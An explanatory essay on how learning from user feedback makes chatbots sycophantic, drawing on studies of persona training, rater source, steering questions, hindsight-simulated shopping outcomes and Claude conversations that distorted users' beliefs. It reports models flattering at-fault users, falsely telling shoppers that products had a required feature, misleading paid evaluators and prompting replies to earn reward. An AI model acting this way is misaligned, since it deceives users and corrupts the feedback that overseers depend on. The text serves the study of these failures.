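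Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault. Each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, while training without any validation-seekers left it unchanged. The model could distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it sided with both more often. The increase was nearly as large for posters at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no such request (13 points).

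Simple averaging could produce this result. Suppose a quarter of users rate reassurance 4 points higher than candor, and the rest rate it 1 point lower. A model that can't distinguish the two groups gets an average rating 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1, or 0.25 points, higher by reassuring everyone, although three quarters of users prefer candor.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it learned to side with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of other users. This is a problem for training with personas, because a persona that records "likes to hear that they were right" would teach the model whom to flatter. Personal information can have some of this effect even without further training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested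 14 models on claims that called for correction or caution. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues used simulated users, and a different simulator might reward flattery less. The effect also varied between training runs. But the comparison is unusually well controlled because only the mix of users changed. Common sycophancy tests barely detected the difference, so a developer could easily miss it.

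Not all sycophancy comes from feedback, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. A chatbot's flattery therefore doesn't prove that users' reactions caused it, and a developer who stops learning from users will not get rid of the problem. The study doesn't cover repeated cycles of release and retraining, in which the effects could accumulate.

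### Whether replies are easier to influence than ratings

OpenAI's update and Williams and colleagues' simulation both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model can influence ratings too. Who gives the feedback may matter more than its form. A user who has just been told that their report is excellent is a poor judge of that response, whether they click or type. An outside rater has less reason to favor the response because the praise isn't for their work.

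Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence for this from three collections of explicit choices. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site whose own users vote. It was 3.4 points among crowdworkers whom Anthropic asked to choose as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points among annotators recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values. The collections also contain different questions and responses, which could explain part of the gap. Models can mislead outside raters too. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead paid evaluators about factual questions and code.

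A model has more ways to influence replies than ratings. It can end a response with a question that steers the user's next message, but it can't change which rating buttons the user sees. In the BlenderBot study, 32.5% of the original chatbot's responses asked for information. This rose to 47.5% with a classifier targeting any reply, and to 60% with one targeting non-negative replies of at least five words. A system that counts engaged follow-up messages as mild approval would reward such questions even if they served no purpose.

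Most of the methods described earlier also rely on a language model to interpret the user's reply, and the user can sway that model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that an objection changed models' answers more often when it came as a follow-up in conversation than when the models were given both positions side by side. They also found that casual objections were more persuasive than formal critiques, even when the casual objections gave no reasons. If a user wrongly insists that the original sales total was right, a model that rewrites its answer in light of the reply may adopt the wrong total, and the system would then record that answer as the better one. With a thumbs down, the system would record only that the user was unhappy.

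Specific complaints can also protect against influence because a system can check them. If a user writes "the total on page four is wrong", a system with access to the report can add up the numbers, whereas "Thanks, that's perfect" gives it nothing to check. Developers could therefore give more weight to replies that make verifiable claims, although many preferences, such as a wish for shorter summaries, can't be verified this way.

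### Feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for feedback only once people know how things turned out. Real outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and some are harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a user talks to the model and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and an evaluator compares the responses only after that.

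Their main test is an online shop. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't and has to ask. A shopper who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without a required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 gives 0.8. Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper and the evaluator during training.

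When the model was trained on immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell below zero. In one example, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of the two models. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

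| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the honest model, because people liked the two models about equally until they found out what they had bought.

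The shop is a favorable case because each shopper has one stated requirement and the product either meets it or doesn't. Participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read prewritten responses. In the board report example, the simulator would have to detect the wrong sales total by itself, and a system that can do that could check the response directly.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot's words can't change the simulator's prediction for a given product. This removes the chatbot's incentive to raise false hopes. But the chatbot still influences which product the shopper buys, so training could teach it to recommend products the simulator overrates.

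In a later reply, a user can report a real outcome rather than a simulated one. They might come back after the meeting and write, "The board spotted a mistake in the sales total." This is much better evidence than the thanks they gave the day before, but the system has to connect it to the earlier response, and many users will never mention what happened.

Users who report back later may still be under the model's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model had distorted a user's beliefs or actions. It found signs of distorted beliefs in about 0.05% of conversations and of distorted actions in about 0.02%. Conversations with the potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude wrote back that they regretted it immediately and that the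 words weren't theirs. A system could learn from those replies. But most of the users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory or another false story still believed it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Learning from their later replies would reinforce the responses that had misled them, so a developer would need evidence from someone other than the user.
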